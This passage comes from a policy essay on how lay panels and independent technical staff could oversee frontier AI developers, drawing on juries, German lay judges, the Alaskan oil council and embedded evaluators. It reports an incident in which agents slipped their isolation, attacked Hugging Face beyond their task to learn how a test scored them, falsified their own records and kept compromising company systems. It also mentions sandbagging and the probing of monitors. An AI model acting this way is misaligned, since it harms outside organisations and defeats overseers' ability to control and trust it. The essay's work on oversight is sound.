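The jurors had to accept a trade-off between how accurate a system was and how easily people could understand it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that researchers can often build an understandable system that is just as accurate. If she is right about the uses the jurors considered, their careful deliberation rested on a false premise. A company could mislead a panel in the same way by claiming that a safer model would necessarily be less useful. Members would need to hear from someone who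 disputes that claim before they start weighing safety against usefulness.

None of these panels had to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release, so they provide little direct evidence about how well laypeople would make that decision.

### Community members on ethics boards

Laypeople can also sit on committees with experts, who can explain the evidence as it comes up. The current NIH guidelines require an institution that does recombinant DNA research to have a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) claims that this kind of public participation produces goodwill and credibility over time. That may be true, but lay members can earn a committee public goodwill without ever changing a decision.

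In the United States, a board that approves medical experiments on people needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. The same person can fill both roles. The board can't approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present, but decisions need only a majority, so the other members can outvote that person.

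In a 2012 study, Charles Lidz and colleagues observed board meetings at American medical centres and found that community members generally participated less in discussions than other members. In interviews that Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo published in 2003, most lay members described their experience as positive, but some felt intimidated or thought scientists did not respect them. Robert Klitzman interviewed board members and staff for a 2012 article and found disagreement about whom the community members were supposed to represent. Some community members struggled with the science, and boards often relied on community members to judge whether an ordinary patient would understand the consent form.

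It makes sense to have lay members review consent forms, because scientists who already understand a study can easily miss what a patient won't understand. The finding that lay members say less is harder to interpret. They may be deferring to the doctors, or leaving the pharmacology to others and speaking only when they have something to add. Counting remarks also misses any improvements that researchers make beforehand because they expect a lay reader.

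An institution usually recruits the community members who sit on its board, and can avoid people who seem likely to cause trouble. A frontier developer that invited two members of the public onto its safety committee could do the same. They might improve the company's explanations, but the other members could easily outvote them, and the company could easily replace them if it controlled their appointments.

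### Lay judges in German courts

German criminal courts give laypeople much more formal power. Citizens and professional judges decide guilt and sentence together, and a conviction requires a two-thirds majority. In a court with one professional and two lay judges, the lay judges can therefore convict or acquit against the professional's wishes. With three professionals and two lay judges, a conviction needs four of the five votes, so the two lay judges can block it by voting together. Lay judges also vote first, which should make it easier for them to disagree with the professionals.

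Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel measured how often lay judges affected outcomes in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972). Deliberations are secret, so they had presiding judges complete questionnaires about their cases. By this measure, lay judges changed the verdict in 1.4% of cases and the sentence in 6.2%.

These figures are far below the 22% of American criminal trials in which Kalven and Zeisel found that judge and jury disagreed, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Germany then had no guilty pleas, so many of its trials involved defendants who had already confessed, which left little to disagree about. The presiding judges may also have underestimated their lay colleagues' influence, particularly if a lay judge's question had gradually changed their minds. Even so, lay judges probably had less effect than their votes allowed.

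Status probably explains part of this. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković, who studied similar courts in Croatia, found that lay judges seldom asked questions during trials and that professional judges did not value their contributions highly. Unequal access to information also matters. German presiding judges read the case file before the trial, but the courts traditionally kept it from lay judges so that they would decide only on what they heard in the courtroom. As a result, the person with the most legal training also knew the most about the case.

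Lay judges had somewhat more effect on sentences than on verdicts. They may have felt more entitled to an opinion on sentencing because it depends more on a view of what someone deserves. Lay members of a mixed committee on frontier AI might likewise argue about who should get access to a model but accept the experts' account of what it can do.

Giving lay members a majority would not solve this by itself, since two lay judges outnumber one professional in many German courts. Having lay members vote first doesn't help much either if the expert has already explained the answer. A committee could ask lay members to write down their views and remaining questions before the experts give an opinion. It would then have a record of how often lay members changed their minds, which Casper and Zeisel had to ask the presiding judges to estimate.

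## Independent technical staff for lay bodies

Lay members of a mixed committee depend on experts who also have votes and usually have more standing. A lay body can avoid this by keeping all the votes and hiring experts who answer to it, as the Cambridge board did when it had the power to hire consultants. How independent this makes the lay body depends on who pays the experts, who chooses them and what they are allowed to see.

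### What the staff would do

Independent technical staff could have helped the panel of twenty citizens in four ways when the developer left 300 longer tests out of its report. Someone who had worked on such tests would have known that developers often run both long and short ones, and would have asked for a list of both. Someone with access to the model could have rerun some tests to check the reported 2 failures in 1,000. A third person could have explained in ordinary words what the model did when it got around its restrictions. If the company sent an advocate, a fourth could have argued against the release.

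One person can't easily do all of this. Members need a fair explanation of the evidence and a one-sided argument from the opposing advocate. If the same employee provides both, members won't know which one they are hearing. The best people to work out what to ask for also come from the companies, because an outsider who is excellent at checking one test may have no idea that the company ran another.

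### Five arrangements

The closest precedent for a staff that serves ordinary residents is in Alaska. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil there in 1989, residents formed the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council to monitor the oil terminal at Valdez and the tankers that use it. The council has 19 member organisations, including communities affected by the spill and fishing, tourism and conservation groups. It employs its own staff and commissions studies, but it can only advise.

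Superfund is the American programme for cleaning up badly polluted sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs it, gives local groups money to hire a technical adviser.

The other three arrangements served people with more influence. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, invited nine public figures to review its health division, DeepMind Health. From 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei ran a centre in Oxfordshire to search for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British phone networks, and a board led by GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, has supervised the centre since 2014. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) explained science and technology to the US Congress from the early 1970s until 1995.

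| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the experts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaskan council | Alyeska, which runs the terminal | The council | $4.2 million from Alyeska in the year to June 2024 |
| Superfund grants | EPA, whose plans the adviser reviews | The local group | Up to $50,000 at first |
| DeepMind Health reviewers | DeepMind | The reviewers | £59,315 in the first year |
| Huawei evaluation centre | Huawei | GCHQ leads senior appointments | 39 staff at the end of 2020 |
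| OTA | Congress | The office, under a board split evenly between the parties | About $22 million a year by the end |

### Money from the overseen party

The overseen party paid in four of the five cases, counting the EPA. The Alaskan council has managed this apparent weakness well. According to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *2024 Financial Statements*, Alyeska paid it $4,214,495, while interest brought in only $96,953. A contract requires Alyeska to provide the money and guarantees the council's independence. A 1990 federal law also gives the council duties. To get rid of the council, Alyeska would have to escape the contract and persuade Congress to change the law.

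The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council uses much of its freedom to study narrow technical questions. Its *Budget Status Report* lists $34,000 for reviewing the system that protects the terminal's metal from corrosion and about $40,600 for an air quality review. Work that the law or the contract requires doesn't have to compete with such projects for money. One proposed example in the council's *Long Range Planning* is the review of oil spill plans, budgeted at $105,000 for the 2026 financial year.

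In 2023 Billie Garde, a lawyer hired by the council, interviewed current and former workers and reported serious weaknesses in how Alyeska managed safety at the terminal. Her report shows what staff can find by talking to employees, who may know about undocumented problems. Alyeska continued to fund the council after the report.

DeepMind was generous too, but its reviewers had no comparable protection. In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) noted that many of the company's ethical commitments went further than the law required, and asked, "could this all be ended?" In November DeepMind announced that its health division would move to Google, which ended the panel, according to Research Professional News.

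In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, the panel's chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, attributes the panel's end to this reorganisation. Techzine, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the reviewers and DeepMind had also disagreed about access to information, whether the panel's recommendations were binding, and how independent DeepMind was from Google. Whatever the main cause, the reviewers could not keep the panel going without the company.

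Public funding can also be withdrawn. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own budget, and they closed the OTA the next year. Critics complained that its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. An AI panel's staff would face the same complaint about speed if they took a year to study a model due for release in a month.

### Choosing the experts and their instructions

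The EPA runs two schemes that differ mainly in who picks the expert. The agency's *Applying for a Technical Assistance Grant (TAG)* describes the first, in which a group can hire its own adviser to explain technical reports, site conditions and the EPA's proposals. Under the second, an EPA contractor supplies scientists and engineers for free. This is easier for residents who have never hired a technical expert, but the contractor has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, whose plan the residents may want to challenge.

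The grants have limits too. Only one is available per site at a time, according to OMB, the White House budget office, so two groups of neighbours who disagree can't each have an adviser. Federal rules also prevent groups from spending the money on new samples or on challenging a final decision. An adviser who notices that the EPA should have tested a particular well can't use the grant to test it. The adviser's main product is a better-informed comment, and since the agency may revise its plans for other reasons, it is hard to credit the grants with changing any particular clean-up.

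Even a small grant takes work to manage. EPA's *Technical Assistance Grant Program* (2000) simplified the application and allowed new groups to receive up to $5,000 in advance, to make the grants easier for communities to use. A lay body needs administrators as well as scientists, or its members will have to do the paperwork themselves.

DeepMind's reviewers had more freedom than the Superfund groups because they could commission new tests. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) admitted that it lacked the expertise to assess the security of the company's systems. It asked three firms for quotations and chose First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks examining DeepMind's data centre, its software development and Streams, an app that alerted doctors to kidney injuries. First Base found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and the panel published the firm's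 reports. DeepMind paid for the work from the panel's budget but did not help choose the firm.

A hired expert answers only the question in the contract, however, and the reviewers limited their questions to DeepMind. First Base examined only systems entirely under the company's control. A lawyer advised the reviewers that DeepMind had processed patient data on behalf of the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, which remained legally responsible for it. Britain's privacy regulator agreed, but also ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind patients' details to test Streams. The reviewers had decided that the hospital's conduct was outside their role, so patients needed somebody else to tell them about it.

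Some gaps had little to do with hired expertise. According to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*, one reviewer told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, although DeepMind said it used none. Another answer showed that the panel had never discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the hospital's data had changed. Permanent staff who followed the project week to week might have prevented the first mistake, but the panel could have avoided the second just by asking.

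In the panel's second year, DeepMind gained slightly more influence over it. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had chosen the original members for their expertise and integrity. Now the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members together, and a DeepMind executive would decide. The company also asked for at least five working days' notice before reviewers published anything outside their annual report. The reviewers agreed to both changes. Neither shows that DeepMind had captured the panel, and notice before publication can prevent factual errors. But a company that approves every new member can gradually replace critics without dismissing anyone.

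### Access and findings

The Huawei centre had the deepest access of the five, since its staff could examine the company's code. In 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of individual products, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). For eight versions of Huawei's software, they also checked that the programs running in British networks came from the code they had inspected, because a company could otherwise sell a different program from the one it showed its inspectors.

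That year the staff found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks. In fixing them, Huawei introduced another major problem. GCHQ's cyber security arm judged the code so poor that it required Huawei to rewrite it all and redesign the product's security. It blamed bad engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted the defects. This distinction mattered to ministers, who couldn't have drawn it from a list of flaws.

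The number of flaws the centre reported rose sharply in 2019, but GCHQ attributed this partly to the staff's growing skill. Lay overseers can easily misread such figures, because incompetent inspectors find fewer flaws and so make a company look safer. According to Commsrisk, a trade website, the board's fourth annual report, on 2017–18, was the first that did not give Huawei's technology a clean bill of health. By then the centre had existed for more than seven years. New staff at a lay body might also need a long time before a reassuring report from them meant much.

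In 1984 the OTA published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the OTA withdraw the paper. The OTA asked outside experts to review the paper and kept it in print after they supported it. Few members of Congress could have checked Carter's physics, but they could see that he had studied classified material and that his critics had failed to persuade independent reviewers.

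Access often comes with a duty of secrecy. Huawei's inspectors needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. By contrast, DeepMind's reviewers signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. Huppert valued this freedom but found that it prevented DeepMind from telling the panel about confidential matters at Alphabet, including some of the decisions that determined the panel's future.

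A lay body could have some staff accept secrecy and see everything, while its members stayed free to speak. Members would then have to rely on staff who could not share all their reasons.

### Who checks the staff?

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as the panel, hires an agent who knows more about the work and has interests of their own, so the principal can't easily tell whether the agent is doing the job well. An adviser might skip a tedious check, soften a criticism to please a future employer, or exaggerate a danger out of sincere belief. Hiring staff therefore makes the panel depend on them instead of on the company, and if it hires a second expert to supervise the first, it has the same problem with the second.

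Checking the checkers is more feasible than it sounds, because each successive checker can have an easier question to answer. The British government paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit whether the Huawei centre could act independently of Huawei. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing and whether Huawei supplied what the centre asked for, but did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work.

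The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that Huawei was late in renewing the letter that gave the centre's director control over money and staff, and that it delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware after the deadline. The board concluded that neither delay had harmed the centre's work. A lay panel could understand findings like these and decide for itself whether they mattered.

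But GCHQ still had to judge whether the inspectors were good at finding flaws, and the public had to trust GCHQ. A citizens' panel could copy the audit of independence fairly easily, but it would struggle to find a technical body with GCHQ's level of expertise and no close ties to the developers.

### Rival teams and re-checks

The panel could hire two teams and have each criticise the other's work. If each team misses 30% of serious flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% will escape both. But some flaws may leave no trace in the records the company hands over, and neither team can find those. If these make up 20% of all serious flaws, and each team still misses 30% overall, about 21% will escape both. The panel would then pay twice as much to reduce its misses by less than a third. It would do better to spend some of the money on getting other records.

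Rivalry can also produce two sets of results and no agreement. In a 1999 article, political scientist George Busenberg compared two disputes in Prince William Sound. In the dispute about air pollution from the terminal, the Alaskan council and the oil industry relied on competing studies and then fought over the science. In the one about tanker safety, they jointly directed a single research team and accepted its findings. A joint team seems better when both sides want an answer, but it is riskier when the company benefits from delay, because the company can slow down research it helps to direct.

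Random re-checks cost less than a complete second team. After the staff report, the panel could pick one finding in ten at random and have an outside laboratory repeat the work. The staff wouldn't know beforehand which findings the panel would pick.

Whether this deters a dishonest adviser depends on the stakes. Suppose an adviser who slants a report gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. Slanting is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is greater than G ÷ (G + L). If the gain is a $50,000 consultancy and the loss is $200,000 in pay and reputation, a chance above 20% is enough to deter the adviser. If the gain is a job worth an extra $1 million, the chance has to exceed 83%. In that case, if re-checking a slanted report exposes it only half the time, even re-checking every report would not deter the adviser.

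Most advisers are probably not this calculating, and an honest person can come to sympathize with a company without expecting a reward. Penalties don't deter unconscious bias, but re-checks can still uncover it if the outside laboratory doesn't share it.

### Terms, dissents and later jobs

Fixed terms protect staff from dismissal for an unwelcome finding and limit the time they have to grow close to the company. But the panel loses experience when their terms end. DeepMind's reviewers thought their original one-year terms were too short for such a complex subject and suggested staggered three-year terms, so that no more than a third of them would leave in any year. Staggered terms would also suit an AI panel's staff, because methods for testing AI change quickly and regular newcomers would bring knowledge that long-serving staff might lack.

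Publishing dissents takes little effort and shows members where the experts disagree. The Huawei board instead worked by consensus and agreed its 2020 and 2021 reports unanimously, although Huawei executives sat on it. The executives' agreement made the criticism harder to dismiss, but readers can't tell whether anyone had wanted it to be harsher. If dissents were published, lay members would face Learned Hand's problem of choosing between experts, and staff might write with newspapers in mind or avoid putting doubts on paper. The panel could ask dissenters what evidence would change their minds, so that it at least knows what to look for.

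A ban on later working for the overseen company is meant to stop technical staff from favoring a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the prospect of a job doesn't always make an inspector lenient. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for law firms that defended clients against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers. They may have been trying to show their skill to future employers. An AI tester could likewise impress a developer by finding its worst flaws.

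Post-employment bans also put good people off. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. If an AI panel imposed the same rule and paid its former staff during that year, it would add a third to the salary cost of each three-year term. If it didn't pay them, they would give up a year's income in a field where their skills date quickly.

### Hiring people who understand frontier AI

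These costs are higher in AI because the developers pay so much. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised salaries of £145,000 for its most senior technical recruits. More than half of that was a special allowance on top of civil service pay of £68,770. In the United States, the main federal pay scale is capped at $197,200 in 2026. Anthropic advertised some research posts in 2025 at $315,000 to $560,000, not counting shares. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

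The Alaskan council's $4.2 million would therefore pay for about 13 researchers at the bottom of Anthropic's range, with nothing left for computers or an office. That sum is less than the average stock awards of three OpenAI employees. But OpenAI was spending that much every eight or nine days to search its records for incidents like the Medicare breach. A levy on the developers could easily pay for a staff of that size, so finding suitable people is a bigger obstacle than money.

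Some experts do accept lower pay. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. But people who give up a large salary to oversee AI may be unusually worried about it. A panel that hired only them might get a staff biased towards finding danger, and the usual safeguards against capture would not detect that bias. This is a reason to include at least one person who thinks the risks are exaggerated.

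Former employees may also still own shares in the company they are checking. At OpenAI's rates, those shares could be worth more than everything the panel would ever pay them. The panel could require staff to sell, but shares in a private company are often hard to sell quickly. It could instead keep these staff out of decisions about their former employer and have them examine its rivals, though they might also gain if a rival were delayed.

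Governments have tried to make public service a step in an industry career. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched the US Tech Force, which aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Private partners, including OpenAI, agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. This is a sensible way to recruit people to modernise a tax system, but it would give the staff of a body that oversees OpenAI an incentive to go easy on a potential employer, which employment bans are meant to prevent.

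A panel wouldn't need a frontier researcher for every job. A good science teacher could explain a failure rate, and an experienced barrister could argue against a release. Specialist security firms could do some of the checking, as First Base did for DeepMind's reviewers. The panel would mainly need a few people who know from working at developers which tests are run and where the results are kept. It could pay them more than the rest of its staff without matching OpenAI's salaries for everyone.

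The panel would also have to employ its technical staff before it had a case. The Huawei centre struggled to recruit because demand for security specialists exceeded supply. In 2019 six people resigned, and at one point the centre had only 34 staff. New recruits worked under escort until they received their clearance, which typically took six months. A panel that started recruiting when OpenAI first warned about Astra would still have been waiting for clearances five months after the release.

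## What outside overseers can inspect at AI companies

However good its technical staff, a lay body can check only what a developer chooses or is legally required to show it. In late 2026, most access is voluntary. Developers have granted more since the summer, when their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

### The current overseers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, under commitments the company made in 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chairs it. When OpenAI made it independent of management in 2024, its other members included a lawyer and a retired general. The committee has a right to internal information, but it depends on staff to learn what to ask about, as did the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

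Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power, because its trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors but have no vote on individual models. The trustees own no shares. They have included the head of a health charity and the head of a national security think tank, so the trust is the closest of these overseers to a lay body. But Anthropic picked the first trustees, who pick their successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

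The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, appoint outside experts to help, and tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UK AI Security Institute has strong technical staff but none of these powers, and tests models only when developers agree.

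METR and similar groups also depend on the companies' agreement, and can do little about a bad finding except publish it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment from companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models. METR reports that donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From January 2028, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state, and would let the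 public report their misconduct. The voluntary White House accord also asks companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

| Overseer | What it can see | Can it stop a release? | What it can publish | Non-technical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee | Internal information it asks for | Yes | Mostly through the company | Yes |
| Anthropic's trust | What the company reports to it | No, but it chooses directors | Mostly through the company | Yes |
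| European Commission | Documents and models, by legal demand | Yes, in the EU | Its decisions, minus trade secrets | Yes, the commissioners |
| UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to show | No | Findings, minus sensitive details | Specialists do the testing |
| METR | What developers agree to show | No | Findings, after the company's redactions | Specialists do the testing |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Records needed for the audit | No | The developer publishes a summary | Depends on the firm |

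None of these bodies has members drawn by lot.

### What each level of access can check

A company's published reports let outsiders check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of AI systems automating AI research. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. A careful layperson could notice a small sample. But nobody can tell from a report alone what its writers left out, such as the 300 longer tests in the earlier example.

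Someone who can query the finished model doesn't need to know about those tests, because they can run their own. The hypothetical model got around its restrictions in 9% of the long tests, so a tester who runs 50 of them has a 99% chance of seeing this at least once. With the short tests, where the rate was 2 in 1,000, running 50 would give only a 10% chance. Queries can therefore show that a safety claim is wrong, but not that the company knew it was wrong. The company may also be able to watch the tests and prepare for them. Google has tried a setup in which it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to a post by its researchers that MINT Lab quotes.

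A finished model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, so testers need a version without safeguards to find out what it can do. METR received such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation and could also read the model's raw reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering. With this access, a failure to complete a dangerous task is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability, although the model might still be deliberately underperforming.

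The developer may also have a stronger model that it uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models. Without this access, overseers could study every product on sale without learning about the model that writes much of the company's code.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Researchers with access to the weights can train the model further to bring out abilities it withholds, or look inside it for signs of deception. If they also have copies of the model saved during training, they can find when a behaviour first appeared. To learn why it appeared, they need the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to search that data after serious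 incidents, and ideally to retrain models with parts of it removed.

To learn what people at the company did, overseers need logs, internal documents and interviews. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Its staff have also spent three weeks at a time trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new weaknesses at both companies that they couldn't have found by reading a description of the systems.

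More technical access is not always more useful to a lay body. A model's weights are the most secret part of the technology, but they contain no evidence about whether a company kept its rules or whether money swayed its leaders. A panel that had to choose might do better with dated emails and a right to question staff than with access to the weights.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

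Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what OpenAI let the investigators see.

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents were trying to do and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and read records of the agents' actions and raw reasoning.

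The inquiry established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack and recognised that it was outside their assigned task. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Some also worked out how to falsify parts of their own records. The investigators found small falsifications, all obvious experiments, in about 7% of the records they examined.

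The investigators got much better evidence because they questioned the first batch. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of a break-in. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated from the results that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

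A lay panel could ask for this kind of check without understanding the attack. The check works because the messages and the agents' records are separate, so comparing them reveals gaps in either. It wouldn't reveal messages the agents sent elsewhere, and the investigators found signs that there were some.

### What the inquiry left open

The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but it meant outsiders could not test whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement put that question out of scope anyway.

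The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The inquiry did not cover the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings in OpenAI's separate report, which METR and Redwood did not check or see before publication.

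The inquiry's scope excluded whether the attack was part of a pattern, a question that has since become a legal dispute. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI may be able to rebut this, but the inquiry can't help either side much. The lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence, since a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that METR could only request.

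The amount of material limited what the investigators could learn, even on questions that were in scope. Many records ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A record of one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes a person roughly 50 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 records would take one full-time reader more than 30 years. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, but the agents made mistakes, and the investigators could check only part of their work.

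The investigators also faced a pressure that more time would not have removed, because METR needs companies to invite it back. They acknowledge in the report that they worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But a body with a legal right to investigate wouldn't have had to consider whether its report would discourage future invitations.

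The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, can compel an airline to produce records and can publish its findings without the airline's permission. In return, people who sue the airline can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, so the airline has somewhat less to fear from cooperating. Lawmakers could make the same bargain with AI developers, though victims would then have to prove their case from other evidence.

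### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* supports this arrangement, arguing that much of the risk depends on how developers use and control their models internally, which outsiders can't learn by testing a product. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

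The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and a source said its talks with some evaluators had moved on within days.

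On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

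Newer evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should do this job.

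Anthropic compares its evaluators to the officials whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR's record is still somewhat reassuring, because it publicly criticised Anthropic's February report and five months later Anthropic gave it deeper access than any other evaluator.

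### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

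The terms are noticeably tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | OpenAI approves whom the team can talk to |
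| Off limits | Customer data, privileged material, model design | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but must confirm what employees say |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is the question a lay body could judge most easily from an assessor's findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's control over the assessors, though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI responds that embedded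 assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The limits on conversation may matter most. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reprints an NPR report. Under that rule, the employee who alerted a director to the unapproved test in India could not have told Apollo much without OpenAI's knowledge.

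In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, other employees may decide that talking to evaluators is risky.

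Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is less limiting than it looks, because if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers who know that OpenAI is withholding something can then treat its silence as a bad sign, as in Milgrom's theory.

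### Secrets and randomly chosen members

Anthropic and OpenAI have spent months negotiating what professional evaluators under confidentiality agreements may see. They would probably be more reluctant to show their files to twenty laypeople. Whether that reluctance is justified depends on the kind of secret.

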